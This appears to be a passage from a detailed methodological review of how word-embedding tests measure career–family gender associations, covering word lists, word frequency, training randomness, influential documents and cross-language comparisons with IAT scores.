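The standard errors for the seven collections are all about 0.4, which reflects the number of gender terms rather than the size of the corpora. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest several causes, including how often each word occurs. However, they calculate the standard error by shuffling the gender terms between the male and female groups 1,000 times and taking the standard deviation of the resulting effect sizes. For n terms in two equal groups, that standard deviation is 2/√(n − 1), whatever the words' scores are. With 26 terms, it is 2/√25, or 0.4. The slightly higher value for children's books would arise if a few terms were missing, which is likely for words such as *bro* in books from before 1923.

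Like the WEAT's p-value, these standard errors don't measure how much a score would change with other telephone calls or books, but they are a rough guide to which differences are worth attention. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.4, their difference has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, so a gap needs to be about 1.1 to reach the usual 5% level. Most of the gaps in the table are much smaller. Adult books score 0.40 higher than adult films and television, a difference that could easily be chance. Pooling the three adult collections gives 0.94 and pooling the three aimed at children gives 0.61, a gap of only about one standard error. A standard test for variation beyond chance across all seven scores gives p ≈ 0.33, so they are compatible with one underlying effect of about 0.76. Since every collection was scored with the same word lists, comparing the collections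 word by word might detect smaller differences.

The parents' score of −0.13 stands out. Charlesworth and colleagues point out that most of this speech comes from mothers talking with their children about daily life at home. They suggest that in that setting both parents may be mentioned equally often with home and with work, in sentences like "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon". They propose checking this with recordings of parents outside the home.

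The explanation is plausible, but the low score may be due to chance. It lies about 2.4 standard errors below the average of the other six, and with seven collections to pick from, chance would produce an outlier like that roughly one time in ten. The children's half of the same conversations, about the same daily life, scored 0.69. However, the parents' vectors are clean enough to show other associations. Their scores for the other three gender associations were all positive, between 0.43 and 0.79, and they gave a strong result, as the other six collections did, on a control test that linked musical instruments with good and weapons with bad.

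### Tweets, medical articles, textbooks and interviews

Chaloner and Maldonado tested five gender associations, and career–family was the only one that reached significance in tweets, with an effect size of 1.31. They had expected a great deal of gender bias in tweets. They suggest that hashtags and unconventional spellings spread a word's meaning over many forms, which would weaken the associations of the standard form.

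More surprisingly, the career–family effect was 1.44 in their Wikipedia sample, slightly higher than in the news vectors with the same method. The sample's compilers had chosen passages so that male and female pronouns would occur equally often, but the association remains if *she* occurs as often as *he* overall and more often in passages about marriages and children. The exact figure deserves little weight because the sample is small, with a vocabulary of only 7,400 words, and one of the career words and one of the family words were missing.

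School textbooks show associations in the same direction. Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024), in *Sexist textbooks*, collected 1,255 English-language textbooks from 34 countries, totalling 37.2 million words, and trained one word2vec embedding on all of them. The table omits this study because it reports raw differences for single words instead of an effect size. For each word, they subtracted its average cosine with 68 male nouns and pronouns from its average cosine with 68 female ones. *Leader*, *authority* and *powerful* leaned furthest towards the male words, and *wedding*, *slim* and *cousins* furthest towards the female words. *Wedding* and *cousins* are also two of the eight family words in the IAT. Every word about home or appearance leaned female, and almost every word about work or achievement leaned male.

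To estimate uncertainty, Crawfurd and colleagues made 50 new versions of the corpus by drawing sentences at random, with some repeated and others left out, and trained a new embedding on each. The spread of the results shows how much a word's score depends on the particular sentences in the books, which none of the standard errors in the table measure.

In the regional comparison, home words leaned more strongly towards women in books from sub-Saharan Africa than in books from Australia, Britain and the United States, but work words leaned less strongly towards men. These two differences would partly cancel out in a single combined score, so it helps that the team reported the words separately. The team could not say much about individual countries. They cite advice to train embeddings only on corpora of at least 1.5 million words. Only ten of the 34 countries had that many, and even among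 those ten the team found patterns hard to discern. The adult scripts and the children's speech in the table, with 2.1 and 2.6 million words, are only a little above that minimum.

The Indian practice interviews had the lowest positive score. Banerjee and colleagues transcribed 888 videos in which coaching institutes prepare candidates for civil service examinations. They used the original career and family words as targets but only three gender words on each side (*male, man, he* and *female, woman, she*). Over five training runs, the score was 0.29 ± 0.07. They describe it as statistically significant, but the 0.07 covers only the variation between runs on the same transcripts. They call the result only a "WEAT score", but if it is an effect size like the others in the table, more than a quarter of random divisions of the sixteen career and family words would score at least as high.

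The interviewers questioned men and women differently. Questions about gender equality made up 4.2% of those put to women and 1.4% of those put to men. Interviewers asked one woman who looked after her children in her absence, and asked a man at the same institute how the poverty line is defined. The embedding probably misses much of this difference, because an interviewer can ask a woman about "your kids" without using a gendered word. This kind of score depends on how people write or talk *about* men and women, so it can miss large differences in how people talk *to* them.

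### Why the scores range from below zero to almost 2

The Google News vectors offer the clearest comparison in the table because two teams tested them with different words. The test with sixteen names gave an effect size of 1.89. Chaloner and Maldonado made the career and family words the targets, compared them with eleven male and eleven female terms, such as *man*, *she* and *grandmother*, and got 1.37. Since the vectors are identical, the drop of 0.52 must come from the test. A different formula for the standard deviation could account for about 0.06 of it, and the rest comes from the choice and arrangement of the words.

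Swapping the targets and attributes was one of two simultaneous changes, and it alters the divisor but not the raw difference. The career and family words are a mixed set, and *wedding* may well lean towards women much more than *home* does. If the raw difference stayed the same, a drop from 1.89 to 1.37 would mean that the career and family words vary within their groups roughly three times as much as the names do, or more. Greater variation within groups may also lower the scores of Charlesworth and colleagues, because *grandma*, *lady* and *herself* are used in far more varied ways than Amy, Lisa and Kate.

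The other change was from names to general gender terms. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, compared the two in a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia. They calculated one gender axis from ten common male and ten common female names, and another from pairs such as *he* and *she*. The cosine between the axes was 0.81, so names and gender terms capture much, but not all, of the same contrast. They also show that names carry associations with race, nationality and age. Names can also carry associations with famous people. The vector for Diana presumably reflects much writing about a princess and her wedding, which would raise the career–family score without revealing anything about women in general.

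The sixteen names may also separate more clearly than most. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) used GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and newswire text and replaced the short career and family lists with much longer ones from a psychological dictionary. The original names still divided clearly, with male names closer to work and female names closer to family. A much larger list of baby names showed only minor differences between the genders. The association may be weaker for names in general, but a long list also includes rare names with unreliable vectors and names that double as ordinary words, and both would make a real difference harder to detect.

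Readers can easily miss such changes because papers often keep the same label for the test. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) describes how Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced the names with general gender words because the names don't appear in WinoBias, a dataset they wanted to compare with. They also swapped targets and attributes. The modified test is still called "WEAT 6", the label for the original career–family test, although scores from the two versions can't be compared.

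Corpus size seems to explain only part of the variation in d. Common Crawl is about 400,000 times as large as the collection of adult scripts, and small corpora give noisier vectors, which tends to widen the spread within each group and lower d. But the small Wikipedia sample scored 1.44, and the biomedical vectors scored lowest, although their vocabulary of 2.2 million words suggests a very large corpus.

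The subject matter of the text better explains the biomedical scores. In medical writing, *management* often means managing a disease and *family* may mean a family of proteins, so the words on the list no longer stand for careers and home life. With a two-word window, the biomedical score was −0.42, compared with 1.37 for Google News with the same word lists. The gap of 1.79 is about two and a half times its approximate standard error of 0.7, so it is one of the few differences between texts in the table that are unlikely to be due to chance.

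With a 30-word window, however, the biomedical score rose to 0.67, only one standard error below the news score. This rise of 1.09 would be unconvincing by itself, but Chaloner and Maldonado saw the scores of all five gender associations move in the same direction. This fits the tendency of wide windows to pick up shared topics.

Recent measurements mostly use newer embedding models and different word lists. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45 for artificial job advertisements in two models that convert a whole passage into one vector. Twenty advertisements that emphasised assertive qualities were closer to male terms than 20 that emphasised cooperative ones. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) gives an effect size of 0.94 for English, based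 on comparing male and female words with stereotyped adjectives and verbs in short sentences. Neither study used the career and family lists or a static embedding, so neither can show whether the association is weaker in recent English. The two highest scores in the table still come from vectors released in 2013 and 2014.

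## How word lists, word frequency and training change the score

The career–family effect size of the Google News vectors fell from 1.89 to 1.37 when researchers changed the test words, although the text and the vectors stayed the same. The score can also change with the frequency of the words, the formula, a few unusual documents and the random numbers used in training, even when people write about men and women in the same way. Using more text or repeating the training reduces some of these problems, but word frequency can push the score in the same direction every time.

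### Names, pronouns and other gender words

The names used in the test to represent men and women can have other meanings. If a researcher converts a corpus to lower case, the name Bill shares a vector with the word for invoices and draft laws, which probably pulls it towards *office* and *business*. This has a limited effect on the score because Bill is only one of eight male names. In the GloVe embedding that Wolfe and colleagues broke down, the raw difference was 0.16. If the other meanings of *bill* inflated that name's score by as much as 0.16, the male average would be 0.02 too high, and the corrected difference would still be 0.14.

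Names also suggest age, class and ethnicity. If all sixteen names share such a feature, its effect largely cancels out, because the test subtracts one group's associations from the other's. The feature distorts the score only if it differs between the male and female lists, for instance if the women's names belong to an older generation. A shared feature still limits what the result covers, since a result based on names like Amy and Lisa may not hold for women called Latoya or Lakisha.

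In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research. Some lists already contained the association they were supposed to measure. One list for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, so women would score as closer to domestic work whatever the corpus contained. Career–family tests that use *mother* and *father* as gender words carry a milder form of this risk, because these are also family words. Antoniak and Mimno also cite work in which switching between names and pronouns changed the gender axis, and some axes turned out to reflect age instead.

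The score also depends on which pronouns or other gender words are used. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 occupations in the Google News vectors with ten pairs of gender words, one pair at a time. Only about a quarter of the occupations were closer to the male word in all ten pairs or closer to the female word in all ten. Agreement between pairs was 0.45 on the kappa coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In 69% of cases, changing the pair moved an occupation's score by at least the standard deviation of common words' scores.

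Small changes in a word's form also mattered. With *she* and *he*, *surgeon* leaned male but *surgeons* leaned female. Agreement between *gal*/*guy* and *Gal*/*Guy* was hardly better than chance (kappa 0.03), perhaps because the capitalised words are often part of people's names.

These results are a serious problem for deciding whether a single word such as *surgeon* is male, but a smaller one for the career–family test. Many occupations probably score close to zero, where a tiny shift can reverse the direction. The career–family test also averages over several gender words. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the vectors in each pair of gender words and found that the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.5 with one another. If all the directions in two separate sets of ten had a cosine of 0.5 with one another, the averages of the two sets would have a cosine of about 0.91, so a list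 of ten pairs is much more reliable than any one pair.

Durrheim and colleagues describe a study with a more favourable result for the same Google News vectors. People rated 54 words, such as *boxing* and *nanny*, for their association with gender, and the ratings correlated at 0.88 with the words' positions on a gender axis. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues compared single word pairs with a psychological inventory of masculine and feminine traits and found an average kappa of only 0.17, with 0.35 for *she*/*he* and 0.07 for *woman*/*man*. Part of the gap may come from the words, because *nanny* has a clearer association with gender than *loyal* or *analytical*. Kappa also counts only the direction of each score, so a word barely on the wrong side of zero counts as a complete miss.

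The career and family word lists separate clearly from each other. Antoniak and Mimno subtracted one list's average vector from the other's to get an axis, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and measured how far apart the two lists fell. Career and family scored 0.933 on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest value they report for any published pair of lists. A pair meant to separate Black and white surnames scored 0.05, and both lists contained Harris and Robinson.

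In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) tested six word lists, including the eight career words and the eight family words, with 23 gender pairs. They found that the scores of words on the same list mostly rose and fell together as the gender pair changed. This doesn't show that all eight career words lean male. If a new pair shifts the career and family scores by a similar amount, the shift cancels out when the test subtracts one list's score from the other's.

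Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code for *Bad Seeds* from scratch because the original was not public, and reproduced most of its results. Pairs of similar lists gave poorly defined axes in news and Wikipedia text, but in book reviews this relationship was almost absent or slightly reversed. A list that works in one corpus therefore needs checking again before it is used in another.

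### Frequent words lean male even in shuffled text

Training on more text doesn't stop word frequency from affecting the score. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) scored whole vocabularies by subtracting each word's average cosine similarity to eight male words from its average similarity to eight female words. In published GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News vectors, a strong male lean appeared only among the 100 most frequent words.

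To test whether common words really occur in more male contexts, the team shuffled the roughly 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling removes stereotypes from the text because it makes each word's neighbors random, but it doesn't change how often each word occurs. Frequent words still leaned male, and the effect was large in both GloVe and word2vec for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more.

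The likely cause is that male words are more common than female ones. In the Wikipedia corpus, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, a second paper by the group (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), helps explain how this affects the cosines. In shuffled text, a frequent word appears near a broad sample of the vocabulary, so all frequent words end up with much the same neighbours and similar vectors. A rare word appears near a small, haphazard sample, so its vector is noisier. Two frequent words can therefore have a high cosine simply because both are frequent. The team found a link between frequency and similarity in all 78 combinations of method and training settings they tried.

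They also changed the frequency of a single word in normal, unshuffled text. They deleted random sentences containing *he*, reducing its occurrences from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 and then 10,000, while *she* stayed above 3 million. Random deletion doesn't change which words typically appear near *he*, so the scores should have stayed about the same. In GloVe, however, *war* and *battle* became female-leaning once *he* was rare enough, and scored as more female than *hostess*. *Lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. In fastText every word eventually leaned female, while in word2vec mainly the frequent words moved. The experiment shows that frequency alone can reverse a score, although the largest cut is far more extreme than any imbalance researchers are likely to encounter.

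How much of this reaches the career–family score depends on the other half of the test. Suppose frequency adds k × log₁₀(frequency) to how male each word appears. The raw difference then contains an error of:

k × (average log₁₀ frequency of career words − average log₁₀ frequency of family words)

The error is zero if career and family words are equally frequent on average, even if *he* is much more common than *she*. If career words are ten times as frequent as family words, the error is k and can be mistaken for the stereotype. If family words are more frequent, the error hides the stereotype. Both IAT lists mix common words (*business*, *office*, *home*, *family*) with rarer ones (*salary*, *cousins*), so the error is probably modest in general text. It could be larger in a specialised corpus, and is especially likely to affect comparisons between business news and household conversation.

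Evidence from balanced text also suggests that frequency did not create the association. The effect size was still 1.44 in Chaloner and Maldonado's Wikipedia sample, which had equal numbers of male and female pronouns, though other gender words were not necessarily balanced. A stronger check would shuffle each corpus and repeat the career–family test on it. The raw difference would then matter more than d, because shuffling may also shrink the spread among words.

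Valentini and colleagues recommend measuring bias with pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead. Subtracting a word's PMI with the male words from its PMI with the female words leaves:

log [ P(word | female words) / P(word | male words) ]

The formula compares rates, so the frequency of the gender words cancels out. It gives the same 2-bit difference between *she* and *he* for *wedding* in the first section's invented corpus. Its scores did not clearly depend on frequency in shuffled Wikipedia, although they leaned slightly male throughout. The measure counts only direct co-occurrence, so it misses links through shared neighbours, and its scores for rare words are noisy.

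### Whether the WEAT overestimates associations

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst argue in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that the WEAT formula itself systematically overestimates bias, and give two mathematical reasons.

One reason is that the WEAT score depends on the lengths of vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased if it has the same co-occurrence statistic with *he* as with *she*, which under their assumptions means equal dot products. But the WEAT uses cosines, which divide the dot product by the vectors' lengths, and length depends on word frequency. Suppose a word's vector has length 4 and a dot product of 6 with both *he* and *she*. If the vector for *he* has length 3 and the one for *she* has length 2.5, the cosines are 6/12 = 0.5 and 6/10 = 0.6. The word appears to lean female although the dot products are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues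 think this usually causes little trouble for gender, because male and female counterparts occur about equally often in most corpora. Judging by their counts, this doesn't seem to be true of *he* and *she* in Wikipedia.

This argument shows that cosines can be distorted, but the distortion can be in either direction, so it doesn't establish a systematic overestimate. The argument also can't easily explain the career–family result. In the GloVe embedding that Wolfe and colleagues analysed, career words were closer to male names by 0.09 and family words were closer to female names by 0.07. Suppose all career vectors share one length and all family vectors another. Correcting for length would then multiply the career cosines by a positive number a and the family cosines by another, b. The raw difference would become 0.09a + 0.07b, which is positive whatever the two lengths are.

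The other reason is that when each of the four sets contains a single word, there are only two target scores, and their difference divided by their standard deviation is always 2 or −2. A researcher can then get almost any result by choosing the attribute words. *Door* was more male than *curtain* when the attribute words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they were *man* and *woman*. Both tests gave the maximum effect size, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report p-values of 0 for them.

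These p-values are an artefact of the strict "greater than" in the permutation formula, which excludes the true division of the target words. Two target words can be divided in only two ways, so counting the true division gives p = 0.5, which is not statistically significant. The example is a good reason to avoid tiny lists, but not a reason to dismiss a result based on sixteen names.

As an alternative they propose the relational inner product association (RIPA), a version of the gender axis described earlier. For a word w and one gender pair x and y, it is:

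RIPA = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

If word2vec vectors reproduced the co-occurrence statistics perfectly, RIPA would equal log [P(w | x) / P(w | y)] times a constant for each gender pair (x, y). This is the same ratio as in the PMI measure, so RIPA can be interpreted directly in terms of the corpus.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also expected RIPA to be robust to the choice of words, and wrote that replacing *man*/*woman* with *king*/*queen* would have a negligible impact. When Zhang and colleagues made that replacement, 91 of the 320 occupations (28%) changed direction. When the gender pair stayed the same, RIPA and the cosine score agreed closely on direction, with an average kappa of 0.83. The choice of words therefore seems to matter more than the choice between these two formulas.

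A third kind of measure counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. Its agreement with the other two, measured by kappa, was only about 0.5. Du and colleagues likewise found low agreement among the three measures using an intraclass correlation, which compares the sizes of scores as well as their order. Yet ordinary correlations between the measures ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 for target words. The measures apparently rank words similarly but differ in how far apart they place them, which is a reason to trust the direction of an association more than its size.

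### Whether training amplifies what the corpus contains

RIPA has an equivalent that can be calculated from the corpus, so Ethayarajh and colleagues could compare a word's gender association before and after training. They calculated the score a word would have if word2vec reproduced the Wikipedia statistics perfectly, then its score in the trained vectors. The table gives the average size of the association, ignoring direction.

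| Words | Number | In the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as *queen* | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as *nurse* | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral, chosen at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training made stereotyped words nearly 80% more gendered on average and left neutral words almost unchanged. *Nurse* went from −0.190 in the corpus to −1.047 after training, where negative values are female, and *housekeeper* went from −0.132 to −0.927. But *doctor*, which leaned slightly female in the corpus, moved closer to zero, and *architect* crossed from slightly female to slightly male.

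They attribute this to second-order similarity. *Nurse* may occur near *she* only a little more often than near *he*, but it also shares many neighbours with *she*, and the compressed vectors reflect those shared neighbours. Neutral words have no consistent set of gendered neighbours, so there is little to amplify.

The exact figures depend on two constants that the researchers estimated. An error in these would scale all the corpus values roughly alike, so it would not explain why the scores of stereotyped words grew and those of neutral words did not. The choice of words is a bigger concern, because the stereotyped words came from analogies that earlier researchers had generated from an embedding. Words chosen because they looked gendered in one embedding are likely to look gendered in another, even if they are less so in the underlying text. This selection could account for part of the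 increase.

"Amplification" here means that an association is stronger in the embedding than in the counts of how often words occur directly together. Shared neighbours are also a property of the text, so someone who thinks of a stereotype as a pattern across many contexts could say that word2vec detects more of the stereotype without adding to it. Because of this amplification, a large career–family score doesn't imply that *she* occurs with *wedding* much more often than *he* does.

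The famous analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" is poor evidence of a gender association, because the method that produces it can easily create the appearance of a stereotype. A program solves the analogy by subtracting *man* from *computer programmer*, adding *woman* and looking for the nearest word. Zhang and colleagues point out that *man* and *woman* have a cosine of 0.77 in the Google News vectors, so the calculation changes the vector for *computer programmer* very little, and the answer will be some word close to it. *Homemaker* is one such word, with a cosine of 0.50. By the same method, man is to *apple* as woman is to *apples*. The small change may still have favoured *homemaker* over other close words, so a gender association isn't ruled out. The WEAT avoids this problem because it compares cosines directly.

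### How a few documents can reverse a score

One way to find out which texts produce a given score is to delete a document, retrain the embedding and see how the score changes, but repeating this for every article in a newspaper archive would take far too long. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimate the change for GloVe without retraining. They subtract one document's co-occurrence counts from the total, estimate how the vectors of the test words in that document would shift if everything else in the model stayed fixed, and recalculate the effect size with the shifted vectors.

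They tested this on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and on Simple English Wikipedia, using a WEAT that compares science and arts words instead of career and family words. They removed sets of documents, retrained the embeddings several times and compared the actual changes in the score with the predicted ones. The predictions accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in those changes in every set-up.

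The science–arts effect size in the *Times* was 1.14. Removing the 0.07% of articles that the method identified as raising it most reversed its sign. Removing 10,000 articles that the team had chosen with GloVe, less than 1% of the corpus, also lowered the word2vec score from 1.35 to 0.11.

Most of the influential articles changed the score in the direction one would expect. Obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men, raised it, while an article about the obstacles women face in astronomy lowered it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the science and arts words on the list, so a search for sentences with both *she* and *physics* would have missed them.

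Many of the articles also contained *astronomy* or *hers*, the rarest words in their sets. A rare word appears in few contexts, so a handful of documents can shift its vector, and the WEAT gives that vector the same weight as any other in its set. Across the test words, the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how much its position changed.

The reversal required a deliberate search for the most influential articles. Removing randomly chosen sets of documents changed a score significantly in only two of 36 cases, about as many as expected by chance at the 5% level. Ordinary gaps in a large archive are therefore unlikely to matter much. Brunet and colleagues did not test the career–family association, but a few thousand pages would be unlikely to reverse it in the 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl. The risk is greater in corpora of a few million words, where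 *cousins* or Donna might occur only a few dozen times.

### Variation between training runs

Because training starts from random vectors, two runs on identical text give different results. In the *New York Times* experiment, the science–arts effect size had a standard deviation of 0.124 between runs. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.175, so two scores could differ by up to about 0.34 without the difference being significant at the usual 5% level. By this standard, the 0.08 gap between Caliskan and colleagues' scores for GloVe (1.81) and word2vec (1.89) is too small to be significant, though both scores are far from zero.

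Du and colleagues studied this more systematically by training 32 embeddings for each combination of three corpora and two algorithms. They measured how consistent each word's score was across runs, where 1 is perfect consistency. Most words had a consistency above 0.6, which they regard as acceptable. In the Wikipedia vectors, about one in 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with about one in 1,000 in the full vocabulary. Random variation is therefore mainly a problem for rare words and small corpora.

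Researchers can resample the text, as Crawfurd and colleagues did with their textbooks, to test how much a result depends on the documents the corpus happens to include. Retraining on identical text can't show this. Durrheim and colleagues review studies that resampled text and call the resulting estimates "remarkably stable and precise". In one study, the 90% interval for the cosine between a gender axis and a *rugged*–*delicate* axis ran only from 0.213 to 0.224. This precision can be misleading, because a common version of the method draws 90% of the data each time. Any two such samples share at least 80% of the corpus, so they vary less than independent collections would.

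Vallebueno and Manning (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, offer a way to estimate uncertainty for GloVe with less computation. Their method, GloVe-V, calculates an approximate variance for word vectors from how well the model reproduces the co-occurrence data. Researchers can include this uncertainty when they compare gender bias, which gives wider margins of error where the data are sparse. This addresses a weakness of the WEAT's permutation test, which treats a vector based on 50 sentences as equally certain as one based on 5 million.

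None of these checks detects an error that occurs in every run. Frequent words still leaned male when Valentini's team averaged over five shuffled corpora, so a score can be highly repeatable and still partly reflect word counts.

### What a trustworthy measurement should report

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) notes that researchers have no standard for what evidence a bias measure needs, and that papers justify their measures with a mixture of intuition, experiments and theory. The experiments above still suggest what a career–family study should include.

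A paper that reports an association score should print every word list, explain where the words came from and say how often each word occurs in the corpus. Antoniak and Mimno sometimes had to extract lists from code, and for one paper they could not find the full list. Occurrence counts would let readers see whether career words are more frequent than family words, and whether any word's vector was learned from very few sentences.

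The study should then repeat the test with names, with pronouns and with at least one other career and family vocabulary. It should also leave out one word at a time and report if the score falls sharply without, for example, *wedding* or *Diana*. Charlesworth and colleagues did part of this by checking their results with a longer list of gender words and with GloVe. Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, similarly used embeddings from different corpora and algorithms to test a gender score for search results.

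Alongside d, readers need the raw difference and the four average cosines used to calculate it, with a margin of error from embeddings trained on resampled documents. Running the same test on shuffled text would show how large a raw difference word frequency alone can produce. A PMI score would show whether the association also appears in direct co-occurrences. If the embedding links women with family but the direct counts don't, the researchers should look for the documents or shared neighbouring words responsible before calling the result a stereotype.

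## Comparing languages, countries and their speakers

The career–family association appears in most languages researchers have tested, though it is often weaker than in English. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared 25 languages and found that speakers of languages with a stronger association tend to show it more strongly on the IAT. Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, compared text from more than 70 countries and found stronger associations in richer and more individualistic countries. Both studies rely on translations of a test designed for English.

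### Translating the word lists

Names such as Greg and Donna have no equivalents in Korean or Arabic. Both studies therefore replaced the names with eight male words (*male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his, son*) and eight female ones (*female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter*), and kept the career and family words from the IAT. The replacement lowers the scores. Lewis and Lupyan got an effect size of 1.78 from English Wikipedia with the original names, but all 25 languages, including English, scored about 1 or lower with the translatable words.

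Native speakers translated Lewis and Lupyan's lists, except for Filipino, where the researchers used dictionaries. Napp, who needed about 80 languages, used Google Translate and repeated the analysis with translations from ChatGPT. Some of the words are hard to translate in isolation. *Office* can mean a room or a public post, and *executive* can be a noun or an adjective. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) offers human translations of association-test lists in 24 languages, but some languages had only one annotator.

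Bengali, Finnish, Turkish, Persian and Indonesian use the same third-person pronouns for men and women, which causes a problem that better translation can't solve. Three of the eight words on each gender list are pronouns, and in these languages they translate into the same words on both lists. These words cancel out, so the raw difference between the lists is five-eighths of what the other five pairs would give alone. A language can therefore score lower because of its pronouns, even if its speakers write about men and women exactly as English speakers do.

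In languages with grammatical gender, embeddings also give inanimate nouns a gender bias. Onnis and Lim, in *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages*, measured how close inanimate nouns are to words such as *male* and *female* in 26 such languages. The nouns tended to be closer to the word that matched their grammatical gender. This was true even of translations of the same noun, such as *spoon*, which is masculine in Italian (*cucchiaio*) and feminine in Spanish (*cuchara*).

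Lewis and Lupyan adjusted for this when a career or family word has both a male and a female form. The Spanish for *children* is *niños* or, if all of them are girls, *niñas*. Using only *niños* would make *mujer* (woman) look further from family than it should, because the genders don't match. They compared *hombre* (man) with *niños* and *mujer* with *niñas*, so that the genders matched in both comparisons.

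The adjustment can't correct for nouns that have only one form. In Spanish, *boda* (wedding) and *familia* are feminine, which would strengthen the association, but so are *oficina* and *carrera* (career), which would weaken it. The net effect will differ between languages, which adds error to any comparison.

### The association in a language and its speakers' IAT scores

The IAT scores in Lewis and Lupyan's study come from 657,335 people in 39 countries who took the test on the Project Implicit website between 2005 and 2016. About 83% were in the United States. The researchers adjusted the scores for age, gender and the order of the test blocks, averaged them by country, and matched each country with its most widely spoken language. They also used fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia in 25 languages and on film and television subtitles in 20.

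They first checked the English embeddings against people's judgements. People had rated 4,671 words from feminine to masculine, and these ratings correlated with the words' gender scores at 0.63 in the embeddings trained on subtitles and 0.59 in those trained on Wikipedia.

The differences between countries are small. The average *D* score was 0.38, and every country's average was in the stereotypical direction. The adjusted country averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, compared with about 0.35 among individuals. In a country with 400 participants, the minimum for inclusion, sampling error alone would be about 0.35/√400, or 0.018. Language might therefore explain small variations in a tendency that all the countries share.

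The table gives the correlations, with 95% intervals, between a language's career–family effect size and other measures. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Compared with | Subtitles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' IAT scores | 0.50 (0.08 to 0.77) | 0.48 (0.11 to 0.74) |
| Speakers' explicit answers | −0.08 (−0.50 to 0.38) | 0.34 (−0.06 to 0.65) |
| Women's share of STEM graduates | −0.55 (−0.81 to −0.11) | −0.19 (−0.57 to 0.25) |
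| Median age of the population | 0.31 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.25 (−0.16 to 0.59) |
| Share of job titles with separate male and female forms | 0.28 (−0.18 to 0.64) | 0.18 (−0.23 to 0.54) |

The correlation with IAT scores is nearly the same in both kinds of text. Translated articles carry associations from one language into another, and when Lewis and Lupyan used only Wikipedia articles originally written in each language, the correlation rose to 0.60. The intervals are wide, however. With a correlation of 0.11, the association in text would account for about 1% of the variation in IAT scores, and with 0.74 it would account for 55%.

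Participants also rated explicitly how strongly they associated *career* and *family* with men or women. These ratings did not correlate reliably with the associations in either the subtitles or Wikipedia. In the subtitles, the correlation with the IAT was much stronger than the correlation with the explicit ratings, but the Wikipedia correlations (0.48 with the IAT and 0.34 with the ratings) are too close to show that text is linked only to implicit associations.

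Lewis and Lupyan call the correlation between the subtitle scores and women's share of STEM graduates "compelling evidence" of a connection with real-world consequences. That description is too strong, because the correlation is much weaker for Wikipedia. The two intervals overlap, so both results could reflect a single moderate relationship, but neither corpus is obviously the better guide to a language. The career–family scores from the two corpora correlate at only 0.51.

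All participants took the IAT in English, whatever their first language. Lewis and Lupyan argue that this makes their result conservative, because an English test should partly hide the influence of other languages. Poor English could also distort scores in some countries more than in others. *Language use shapes cultural norms* (Lewis and Lupyan, 2018), an earlier version of the study, checked for this and found that a country's English proficiency didn't predict its IAT scores once gender equality was taken into account. Participants who choose to take an English-language test on an American website may still be unusual in their own countries, and more so in some countries than in others.

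A country's age structure is a more likely confounder, since IAT scores are higher in countries with older populations (r = 0.61), even after adjusting for each participant's own age. Estimates from the published correlations suggest that holding median age constant lowers the correlation between text and IAT scores from 0.48 to about 0.43 in Wikipedia and from 0.50 to about 0.41 in the subtitles. With 20 languages, a correlation of 0.41 is no longer significant. In another model, the association in the language still predicted IAT scores after controlling for both median age and national income.

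The 25 languages are also not independent cases. *Parasites and politics* explains that cultures can resemble each other because they share ancestors or are neighbours, and that treating them as unrelated can produce spurious correlations. Fifteen of Lewis and Lupyan's languages are Indo-European, including Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, and Indonesian and Malay are closely related too. If the 25 languages carried only as much information as 16 independent ones, a correlation of 0.48 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

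This problem is common in research on countries. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* reanalysed 12 published correlations, and half failed to replicate with stricter controls for distance or cultural relatedness.

### British and American English

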